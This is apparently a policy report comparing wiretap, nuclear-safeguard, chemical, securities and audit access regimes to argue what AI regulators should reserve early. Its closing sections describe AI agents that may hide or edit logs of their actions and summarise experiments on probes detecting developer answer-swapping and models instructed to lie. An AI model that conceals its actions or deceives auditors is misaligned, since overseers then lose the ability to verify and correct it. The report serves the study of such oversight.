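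Congress authorised $500 million for the older equipment over fiscal years 1995 to 1998. The fund eventually received almost all of it, but about four-fifths arrived in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. The FBI spent most of the money on bulk software licences from manufacturers, so that phone companies could get the tapping software free. The licences didn't cover the cost of getting it running.

CALEA's results were poor. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) that after ten years and more than $450 million, the FBI believed that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had the software activated. The FBI estimated that about half of older mobile switches and 90% of newer ones did. The auditors couldn't confirm any of these figures because CALEA didn't require companies to report whether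 they complied, and the FCC didn't have a complete list of the companies.

The Office of the Inspector General also asked five landline companies for their own counts of compliant switches. The companies claimed that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39%). These figures are unaudited, cover only five companies, and imply far higher compliance than the FBI's estimate. The gap between old and new switches still supports building access in from the start. It doesn't show how much cheaper that is, because the companies with unfinished older switches said they were waiting for the government to pay. One company asked for $170 million when the fund had about $45 million left.

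### Delays, fees and a wider reach

Arguments over technical standards caused most of the delay. CALEA let the industry write the standard, and the version it published in December 1997 left out nine functions the police wanted. The Justice Department complained to the FCC, which ordered six of the nine in 1999. The industry appealed, and a court sent four of the six back to the FCC in 2000. The FCC confirmed all six in 2002, more than three years after the original October 1998 deadline for a working system.

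Meanwhile, suspects had switched to mobile phones. By 2004, 88% of authorised wiretaps involved portable devices, but the FBI was still negotiating to update old landline switches. When auditors asked for examples of failed interceptions, the FBI produced 23, none of which involved a landline. The Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider whether further spending on landlines was worthwhile. By the time officials could use the access they had reserved, they needed a different kind, which is the wrong-interface problem from the Oxbow cost calculation on a national scale.

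Police valued the software where it worked, because a company could set up a tap from a central office, and its staff and the police no longer had to go to the switch. But companies charged about $2,200 for a tap with the new features, compared with about $250 for a traditional one. Some police agencies said they couldn't afford as many as they wanted and used the older method, even though the government had paid for much of the new capability.

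CALEA's coverage also grew. The law exempts "information services", such as email, but lets the FCC include any service that replaces a substantial portion of local phone service if that is in the public interest. In 2004, the Justice Department and two of its agencies asked the FCC to read the law more broadly. The FCC (2005) then brought in broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. It gave them 18 months to comply, and the FCC (2006) later confirmed the deadline as 14 May 2007. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported in *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC* that the agency had also ruled out reimbursing companies for the work.

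Universities went to court, arguing that rebuilding their campus networks would cost too much. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC by two votes to one. Private networks stayed exempt, except for the equipment linking them to the public internet. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he considered broadband an information service, which Congress had excluded.

People who fear that access laws expand can fairly cite this case, because an agency extended a telephone law to the internet without another vote in Congress. But Congress had written the clause that allowed the extension, and without that clause the law would have covered a shrinking share of people's communication. The extension required more companies to build taps, but police still needed the same lawful authority for each interception.

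### When other people use the door

The most serious objection to CALEA is that anyone else who gains access to the wiretapping capability built for the police can use it too.

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They did it by secretly switching on interception functions that the equipment supplier, Ericsson, had included in the network's software. Nobody was monitoring these functions because nobody was lawfully using them. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program for managing lawful taps, which would also have recorded them, so its staff had no ordinary record in which the intruders' taps would have appeared. Engineers found the intruders' hidden software only after it interfered with the delivery of text messages.

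The American case came to light in 2024. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight US communications companies. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026), the group reached systems that carry out lawful interception requests. It was able to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their election campaign.

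The FCC attributes the break-ins to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, so the hackers' entry should not be blamed on the access built for police. But the interception equipment installed under CALEA was valuable to hackers once they were inside. Without it, they would have had to find their own way to pick out particular people's calls, and they could not have learned from the network whom the police were watching.

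Wiretap data can also be exposed by a breach at the government agency that stores it, however well the phone company guards its switches. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a system holding surveillance data, and Nextgov/FCW's sources said the breach had exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) describes the networks as ones the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm.

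American regulators have not settled on a response. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA requires companies to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said companies were unlikely to meet that duty without basic practices such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. It also proposed detailed security rules for a wide range of communications companies.

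In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew both. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about taps in one part of a network into a code for managing the whole network, and that the agency had not asked for public comment first. It preferred companies' voluntary commitments to fix vulnerable equipment faster and share more information. Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025) reports that industry lawyers thought the ruling would undermine that cooperation. The FCC may be right about the law, but the withdrawal left the companies' promises as the main new protection.

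Outsiders have had trouble checking those promises. Senator Maria Cantwell said in February 2026 that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give her the security reviews they had commissioned from the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, and had stopped Mandiant from releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). AT&T declined to comment. Congress had secured police access to these networks decades earlier, but Cantwell could not get a report on whether the Chinese hackers were out of them.

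Senator Ron Wyden's *Secure American Communications Act* would require the FCC to write binding security rules for telecom companies, and would require the companies to test their systems and hire an independent auditor every year. A bipartisan bill from September 2026 would instead create a voluntary framework of best practices and independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

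### Nuclear plants on paper

Nuclear inspections began because a reactor or uranium plant can serve peaceful purposes for decades but contain material that may also be usable in a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These checks, called safeguards, also apply to countries that nobody distrusts.

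The IAEA's inspectors work much like accountants. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A gap may result from theft, diversion to a weapons programme or a measurement error. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, in time to act on it. It sets this quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

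To account for nuclear material, inspectors need to know where it enters a plant, where workers store it and where a camera would have a clear view. Each country therefore reserves for the IAEA a right to receive design information and to visit the plant to check that the drawings are accurate. Under the model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1971, countries were to provide this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. A more detailed rule, known as Code 3.1, set the normal deadline at 180 days before the first delivery. Since a large plant takes years to build, a government could lawfully keep it secret until it was nearly finished.

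Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium in Iraq. Inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre and correctly reported that none was missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered the programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

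In 1992 the IAEA began requiring countries to report new nuclear plants earlier. Under modified Code 3.1, a country must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, years before there is any nuclear material to divert. It must update that information as the project develops.

The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997 to deal with buildings that a government never mentions, a problem that an earlier deadline does not solve. Countries that adopt the protocol declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples from surfaces, which may carry traces of undeclared work. The host country can arrange a visit in a way that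 protects commercial secrets. Access remains selective because the IAEA is not allowed to check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Each country has to agree to a protocol before it applies, and more than 140 have brought one into force.

### Who pays for safeguards, and what early plans save

The IAEA's member states fund its inspections mainly through their regular contributions, which they owe whether or not they are suspected of a violation. Each country also bears the cost of its own compliance, but the IAEA reimburses extraordinary expenses caused by its requests if it agreed to do so beforehand.

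Considering inspection from the first drawings of a nuclear plant, a practice called "safeguards by design", can reduce costs for both operators and inspectors. An architect can leave space for a camera, run a power cable to it and make sure that a crane won't block its view. Adding the camera later might mean drilling through a thick concrete wall in a radioactive area while the plant stands idle. Good placement also lets some instruments send data automatically, so inspectors interrupt the operators less often.

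Some checks become impossible if inspectors arrive too late. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used nuclear fuel, radiation eventually makes many of the rooms containing pipes inaccessible. Inspectors at the Rokkasho plant in Japan examined the pipework during construction, when they could still compare it with the drawings.

Designing nuclear plants with inspection in mind is voluntary, and its total saving is difficult to measure because nobody builds the same plant both ways to compare. The engineering argument is convincing for anything that involves walls, cables and radiation, but less so for equipment that will be obsolete before the plant opens, as CALEA's experience with landlines suggests.

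### What Iran could refuse

Iran's case shows both the achievements and the limits of modified Code 3.1. In August 2002 an exile opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted the modified code, so it could argue that it owed the IAEA no design information until 180 days before uranium arrived. It accepted the modified code in February 2003.

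In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to an earlier rule on when it had to tell the IAEA about new nuclear facilities. The IAEA replied that a country couldn't change the arrangement on its own. Two years later Iran disclosed Fordow, another enrichment plant, which it had been building inside a mountain. American, British and French leaders announced the plant publicly shortly afterwards. The IAEA concluded that Iran had broken its obligations by not reporting it sooner.

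The earlier deadline didn't make Iran send the drawings for Fordow, but it made the failure to report the site a breach in itself. Officials had needed to argue about what the construction at Natanz was for, whereas at Fordow nobody had to prove that Iran meant to build a bomb. A reporting duty that applies early is therefore useful even against someone determined to evade it, provided that somebody else discovers the evasion, as foreign intelligence services did by watching Fordow.

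Iran's later conduct shows how much the right of access depends on the state's consent and on the consequences of refusal. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran promised to follow modified Code 3.1 and to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped honouring both promises. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. The IAEA still had its legal rights under the safeguards agreement, but it could no longer verify a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

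### What carries over to AI

The early trigger for building and reporting is the feature of both regimes that AI law can copy most directly. An AI law could follow modified Code 3.1 by making Oxbow notify the regulator when it decides to train a large model, so that they can agree before training starts on which logs and checkpoints to keep. If the duty began at release, the regulator would be like an inspector under the 180-day rule, who sees a plant after the important choices have been made.

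CALEA's separation of building from use also carries over. Oxbow could have to maintain an evaluator interface at all times, while the law specifies who may use it and on what grounds. An employee of the company could have to open it for each session, as at a phone company. The Greek case is a reason to record every session from the day the interface exists, even if years pass before an official needs it. (Access for AI evaluators brings further security risks of its own.)

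The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required US phone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. It treated older equipment as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it, which gave companies little reason to hurry. It also did not require companies to report whether they had complied, so after a decade nobody knew how much access the money had bought. An AI law could avoid both mistakes at little cost by requiring developers to pay for audit access in new systems and to demonstrate regularly that it works.

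CALEA is a weaker precedent for deciding what access to reserve. Congress knew exactly what it wanted to preserve, because police had been tapping phones for decades. It could list the functions in a page of statute, and the industry and the FBI still argued over the details for years. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models. An auditor may need to look for a capability that no one has yet described, which lowers the option value of any specialised tool built today.

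A wiretap also has a target, so a judge can ask why the police want to hear that person's calls and refuse if the reason is weak. A routine inspection of Oxbow has no suspect, so requiring a court order for each one would bring back the demand for prior evidence that early access is meant to avoid. Nuclear safeguards are the better model here because they apply to every country with relevant material and don't imply an accusation.

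Nuclear inspectors can count the material they monitor, though imperfectly. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. But inspectors know which substance matters and roughly how much of it is dangerous. If someone stole a copy of Oxbow's model, the original would still be there, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and there is no agreed number of weights equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium.

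Computing power is the closest substitute for nuclear material, since chips are physical objects and laws already use training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. An inspector could check whether Oxbow's declared training runs account for the work its chips did. This would help her find a hidden model, much as nuclear material accounting might reveal missing plutonium. It wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

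## Industries where access was sought late

The argument for early access assumes that a regulator who waits will have more trouble getting information, or will get less of it. Chemicals, securities trading and company audits are better tests of this assumption than wiretaps and nuclear safeguards, where governments arranged much of the access in advance. In each of the first three, American officials spent more than ten years trying to get information they already needed.

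### Chemicals that nobody had to test

Tens of thousands of industrial chemicals were already on sale when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and the act left them on the market. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make a manufacturer test one of them, it had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made enough of it that people or the environment could face substantial exposure. It then had to write a formal rule, which companies could challenge in court.

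Either finding requires evidence, and companies held much of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that fourteen years after the act, the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) put the number of chemicals with complete test data at 22. By 2006, GAO reported, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979.

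Even when the EPA could make its finding, it could wait five to seven and a half years for data on whether a chemical was harmful. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a testing rule could take three to five years to finalise, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry out the testing.

Voluntary requests worked better for a while. Under a voluntary programme, companies provided data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year, more than ten times as many chemicals as the EPA had covered through legal requirements. But the industry would not agree to supply data for over 200 other high-volume chemicals, and the EPA still needed a finding for those before it could require the data. Companies also introduced about 700 new chemicals a year, and GAO told Congress in 2009 that they generally didn't test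 these for toxicity unless they had to.

Congress removed much of the obstacle in 2016, forty years after the original act. The EPA can now order tests without writing a rule, and it no longer needs a finding of risk when it wants the data to evaluate a chemical. It has still missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals since then. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributes this partly to poor workforce planning, so the EPA gained the right of access without reserving enough capacity to use it.

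This history is stronger evidence about what should trigger access than about when to seek it. Congress legislated in 1976, but under its law the EPA had to produce evidence about a chemical before it could require more from manufacturers. The European Union legislated thirty years later and largely avoided this problem by requiring manufacturers to submit safety data to keep selling their existing chemicals.

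### Fourteen years to follow a trade

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses in less than an hour. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later.

No single record followed an order from one market to another. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the separate sources investigators used instead. They could request "blue sheets" from brokers, but these listed only completed trades and left out changed or cancelled orders. An audit trail from 1996 covered Nasdaq shares at first and other shares later, and another from 2000 covered options. Combining these sources was slow and error-prone because they used different formats and sometimes had no identifier in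 common.

Twenty days after the crash, in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), the SEC proposed a single database of orders and trades across the country's stock and options markets. Its staff had presumably started work before the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and gave the exchanges 270 days to submit a plan, but it didn't approve one until November 2016. In July 2024, twelve years after the rule was adopted, the exchanges told the SEC that the database was complete.

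It also cost far more than officials had expected:

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building the database | $65 million | About $1 billion |
| Running it for a year | $55.8 million | More than $248 million budgeted for 2025 |
| Records received in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The $1 billion figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a research group's submission, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release*. Running costs have fallen since 2025, but the revised budget of $147 million in Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) is still more than two and a half times the original estimate.

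These overruns are not proof that building the database late raised its cost. The 2025 running cost was more than four times the estimate, but the number of records had grown more than tenfold, so the actual cost per million records was about $1.60, compared with an estimate of about $3.80. A database built in 2000 would have had to handle the same growth in trading.

The construction cost is somewhat better evidence, because part of the work was getting firms with incompatible systems to report in a form that one database could link. But large software projects often go over budget, and implementation of the wiretapping requirements for phone companies also ran years late, even though Congress had acted in advance.

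### The lawsuits over the trading database

Under the original plan, the database would have held customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC waived that requirement in 2020. In February 2025 it waived the collection of American customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and in January 2026 it made the changes permanent. An investigator who notices suspicious trading can still track a customer through the database by a code, but must ask brokers who the customer is.

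Removing the names didn't end the privacy dispute. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, has been suing the SEC since 2024 on behalf of two investors and a research centre. The group's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) argues that the government is unconstitutionally seizing everybody's trading records first and searching them for wrongdoing later. A judge suspended the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the database, but firms still had to keep reporting (Katten, *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*). When the SEC asked for another six months in July 2026, the court had still not decided whether the database was lawful.

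The other dispute is over who pays for the database. The exchanges lent the money to build it, and in 2023 the SEC approved a formula for charging brokers part of the cost. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, threw out that order, though it didn't object to the formula itself. It held that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their own share on to brokers, and that the agency's economic analysis had ignored the database's actual costs.

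In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula as a stopgap. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) bars anyone from billing brokers for the database after 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. Within days, a trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities went back to court, and SIFMA, another trade association, asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

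In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database and pay for it with money from Congress. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC would keep the existing system because it still considers the database necessary. By then the system had been running for two years, but its legal and financial arrangements were still temporary.

### Audits that inspectors could not see

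Congress granted the right to inspect company auditors long before inspectors could use it in China. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including audit firms based abroad.

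Chinese authorities refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect audit firms in their territory, in a stand-off that the law firm Orrick (2022) says lasted more than a decade. American investors were relying on those firms' audits during this time. According to the PCAOB, 15 firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong issued audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion, in the 13 months to September 2021.

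In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. China softened its position in April 2022 and signed an agreement on inspections that August. Thirty PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two firms' audits of eight companies, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

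The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the new law with giving the board the leverage it had lacked. The board has reason to praise a law that strengthens it, but the timing supports the claim, since access came within two years of the threat of a ban, after more than ten years of refusal. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022) warns that the threat could return, because the board must judge every year whether it still has full access.

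As with Iran's nuclear plants, the value of the legal right depended on the consequences of refusing. A country that passes a law to inspect foreign AI developers could face the same difficulty, particularly if a developer's own government tells it not to cooperate. The right might then go unused for years until someone found a penalty that mattered to that government.

### Five costs of waiting

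The costs in these three cases fall into five kinds, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Cost | What it means | Evidence from the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical refitting | Changing systems already in use so that someone can inspect them | Clearly expensive for trading, but nobody knows what an early start would have saved |
| Lost records | Evidence that nobody kept and nobody can recreate | Weak |
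| Bargaining power of the inspected party | Delays and concessions that a firm or government can extract because others depend on it | Strong for audits in China |
| Legal entrenchment | Laws and business arrangements that settle around the lack of access and are then hard to change | Strong for chemicals |
| Harm during the delay | Damage that earlier access might have prevented | Plausible but unmeasured |

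Adding audit systems late should be easier for an AI developer than it was for the stock markets. Oxbow controls its own servers and could add a logging system without asking anyone, whereas the trading database needed dozens of exchanges and the whole brokerage industry to report in compatible ways. A regulator who wanted to trace a model through the many businesses that use it would face a problem more like the stock markets' one.

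The chemicals case shows the difference between delayed and lost evidence. A laboratory can test a chemical for toxicity in 2026 much as it could have in 1979, so the EPA's failure to test it earlier didn't destroy that evidence. But nobody can now measure how much of it a factory worker breathed in 1985. The blue sheets omit cancelled orders, but they are a less clear example of loss because exchanges and brokers often held that information elsewhere.

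A company's bargaining power with a regulator tends to grow as more people depend on what the regulator wants to inspect. Far fewer Chinese companies had American listings in 2002 than in 2021, so an early ban would have affected fewer investors. By 2021, the harm a ban would do to American shareholders made the threat harder to carry out. If thousands of businesses run on Oxbow's model by the time a regulator asks to inspect it, a threat to withdraw the model will be harder to carry out for the same reason.

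The original rules for existing chemicals stayed in force for four decades because they were entrenched in law, even though GAO repeatedly reported that few chemicals had been tested. Manufacturers had no duty to produce the missing data, and the EPA had to overcome the same legal hurdle for each new testing rule. A bad access law can therefore itself obstruct access, even if it is passed early.

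The harm done during the delay may be the largest of the five, but it is also the hardest to count, because without tests nobody can say how many people untested chemicals injured. The harm in the auditors' case is also hard to measure. Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* says that the first inspections found numerous deficiencies at the firms, but a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false or that investors lost money.

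Four of these problems fit the rule for deciding whether to reserve access now. Refitting, bargaining and entrenchment make later access more expensive or slower to obtain, and harm accumulates while the regulator waits. Lost records need separate treatment because later spending cannot recover them.

### The case for acting late

Regulators who wait for a failure know what went wrong. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC could see that it needed to track orders across markets, and after Enron, Congress could see that auditors needed oversight. An official designing either regime ten years earlier would have had to guess what was needed, and might have made companies pay for years to collect the wrong information.

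The history of trading records partly supports this. The audit trails of 1996 and 2000 each began with one part of the market, and neither could be used to trace an order across all of it. But both trails came out of SEC settlements over earlier trouble in particular markets, and they were too narrow for a crash that spread across several. A rule written in response to one failure may not cover the next, even if it addresses the first well.

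The incomplete records were still useful. Investigators in 2010 would have been worse off without the 1996 trail, and regulators extended it to more shares and kept it until 2021, when the new database could replace it.

The SEC also scaled back its demands for a consolidated audit trail. It dropped its proposal for real-time reporting before it adopted the rule in 2012, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* explains, and later gave up customers' personal details. In March 2026 it let the exchanges delete data more than three years old and stop producing some of the intermediate links between records unless an official asked for them (SEC, 2026). These and earlier changes have cut the projected running cost by more than $100 million a year. Some of the cuts reflect pressure to save money, but they suggest that the rule demanded more than regulators needed, even though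 its drafters knew about the crash.

The chemical industry better supports the case for waiting. A standard set of tests chosen in 1976 would probably have left out hormone disruption, which became a major concern for regulators only in the 1990s. Manufacturers would have spent a great deal testing thousands of substances, many of them harmless, and would then have had to test some of them again. The waste would have been mostly financial, though, because laboratories can repeat tests when scientists discover a new hazard.

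Cases like these probably exaggerate how difficult it usually is to get access late, because regulators who struggle for years leave behind more audits, court judgments and complaints to study than those who get what they need in a week. Outside investigators, for example, published findings on the 2026 attack on Hugging Face within about two months, but only because OpenAI agreed to give them access.

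## What AI auditors need, and what cannot be recovered later

Investigators can examine only what a company has kept. Some of the evidence an auditor might want from Oxbow will be just as useful in two years, but some will be gone by next month. If the official can't reserve everything, she should start with the evidence that will disappear, which isn't always what auditors request most often.

### What Oxbow can supply later

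Query access is the easiest kind of access to postpone, because an engineer can set up an auditor's account within hours as long as Oxbow has the model's weights. But companies update their products, and an auditor who wants to know how the model behaved in March needs the March version, along with the filters, tools and standing instructions used with it. Keeping old weights therefore matters more than building any particular way to query them.

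Running a saved conversation through the same weights can usually reproduce the output probabilities and internal activations. In their experiments on what auditors need, Goyal and colleagues fed about 21,000 saved conversations back through the four language models that had produced them, and recorded the activations and the probability each model gave to the words of its earlier reply. The replay took the equivalent of 2.4 hours on one AI chip. The activations filled about 70 gigabytes, or more than three megabytes for each exchange of a few sentences. Oxbow could use much less storage by saving the text of every conversation and regenerating activations only for the few that matter.

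An auditor can replay a conversation faithfully only with the exact model and the exact text, including the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message) and the markers that separate the speakers. Goyal and colleagues checked their replays by also running 100 conversations per model in a deliberately wrong format. Three of the four models gave clearly lower probabilities to their own replies, but the difference was small for Mistral. An auditor with incomplete records might therefore get misleading activations without noticing.

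Source code also survives well, because version control software keeps old versions by default. An auditor can buy computing power later too, though perhaps at a high price and after a wait.

### What disappears

Training checkpoints are much harder to replace. Developers save them mainly in case a machine fails during training, and have little reason to keep them afterward. To recreate one, Oxbow would have to repeat the training run up to that point, at great expense, and small differences in timing and arithmetic between machines would probably produce a slightly different model. The official would need old checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a dangerous skill, or whether a late stage of training had taught it to hide one. Storage is a minor obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up two terabytes, so 20 checkpoints would fit on a few hard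 drives, although protecting the drives from theft would cost more than the storage itself.

Oxbow will probably keep most of its training data for reuse. But it may not record which data went into each run or what changes engineers made partway through. Privacy law may also require it to delete some personal data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from how well its attempts score. Those attempts are also training data, and they are lost unless the company saves them.

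The evidence most easily lost concerns agents, which are models that pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for covert scheming, points out that agents are non-deterministic, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. The websites and servers an agent interacted with will also have changed. If Oxbow's agent did something strange, running it again may not reproduce the behaviour, and the transcript may be the only evidence.

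That transcript should include the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts or answers. Products often show users only a summary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside AI companies. A company that deletes this text can't reliably regenerate it, because the model may reason differently the next time.

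Monitoring logs record an agent's external actions, such as which files it opened and which servers it contacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that models are starting to hide evidence of their actions, and that companies should treat the tools that record those actions as critical to security. An agent that can edit its own logs can remove the evidence the official was counting on, so Oxbow would need to write the logs to storage that its models have no permission to change.

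Documents and interviews fall between these extremes. Oxbow can hand over a risk assessment years later if somebody wrote one and no automatic deletion policy removed it. Employees can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, but they forget, and the engineer who ran the training may have joined a competitor by the time the official calls. Keeping a list of who was responsible for each stage takes almost no effort, and an investigator can use it to find the right people.

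### How far extra queries can replace deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box access, partly because an auditor can try only a limited number of inputs, her expectations influence which ones she picks, and she may misjudge what caused an answer. If Oxbow refuses to open its model, the official would still need to know whether she could make up for that by asking the model more questions.

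Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying three resources together: access, data and compute. The levels of access, from least to most, were the model's final answer, its output probabilities, and its hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and answer. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit. For each combination, they ran the audit 64 times with different random choices and plotted the best score. When two combinations gave equally good audits, comparing them showed how much of one resource an auditor could trade for another.

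Their simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap. If a model approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 0.20. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different fairness gaps, used 1,155 to train the probe, and kept 253 for the final test. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and anyone who can query the model can see its outputs.

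Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In the manipulation task, the developer secretly answered some queries with the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite answer. The probe had to detect these swaps in 1,500 small classifiers, using between 1 and 1,400 query points for each. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

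With only the final answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These averages include audits with a single query, which did little better than guessing even with full access. Beyond about 100 queries, more data barely helped. An official who suspected Oxbow of swapping answers in this way could not make up for black-box access with a bigger budget.

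The lie-detection task used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Each had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Llama, for example, claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probes learned from 100 to 3,000 such conversations per model, and Goyal and colleagues tested them on statements that they had not seen. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

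| What the auditor can see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The reply and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| All of that and one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of that and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Lies were easier to detect using one hidden layer from 100 conversations than using the replies and their probabilities from 3,000. On average, more data could therefore replace only some of the missing access. For Mistral, though, 3,000 conversations did make up for the missing layer, and Gemma's lies were fairly easy to spot from the text alone. A rule that sets the necessary level of access by testing one model may therefore be wrong for another.

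The probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. In some of these, a user announced a harmful plan and the model falsely denied knowing something, or deliberately gave a wrong answer. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberate wrong answers, Llama's probes scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra training conversations slightly lowered the average score of probes with access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which the harder cases did not include.

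That drop affects whether an audit is worth having. If suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, one that scores 0.99 catches about 98% of lies and one that scores 0.67 catches about 25%. In the earlier example of the cautious official, an audit with the same rate of false alarms had to catch more than 60% of dangerous models to be worth anything. The comparison is loose, because an auditor can combine evidence from many replies, but it shows that access to activations may achieve little against an unfamiliar kind of deception.

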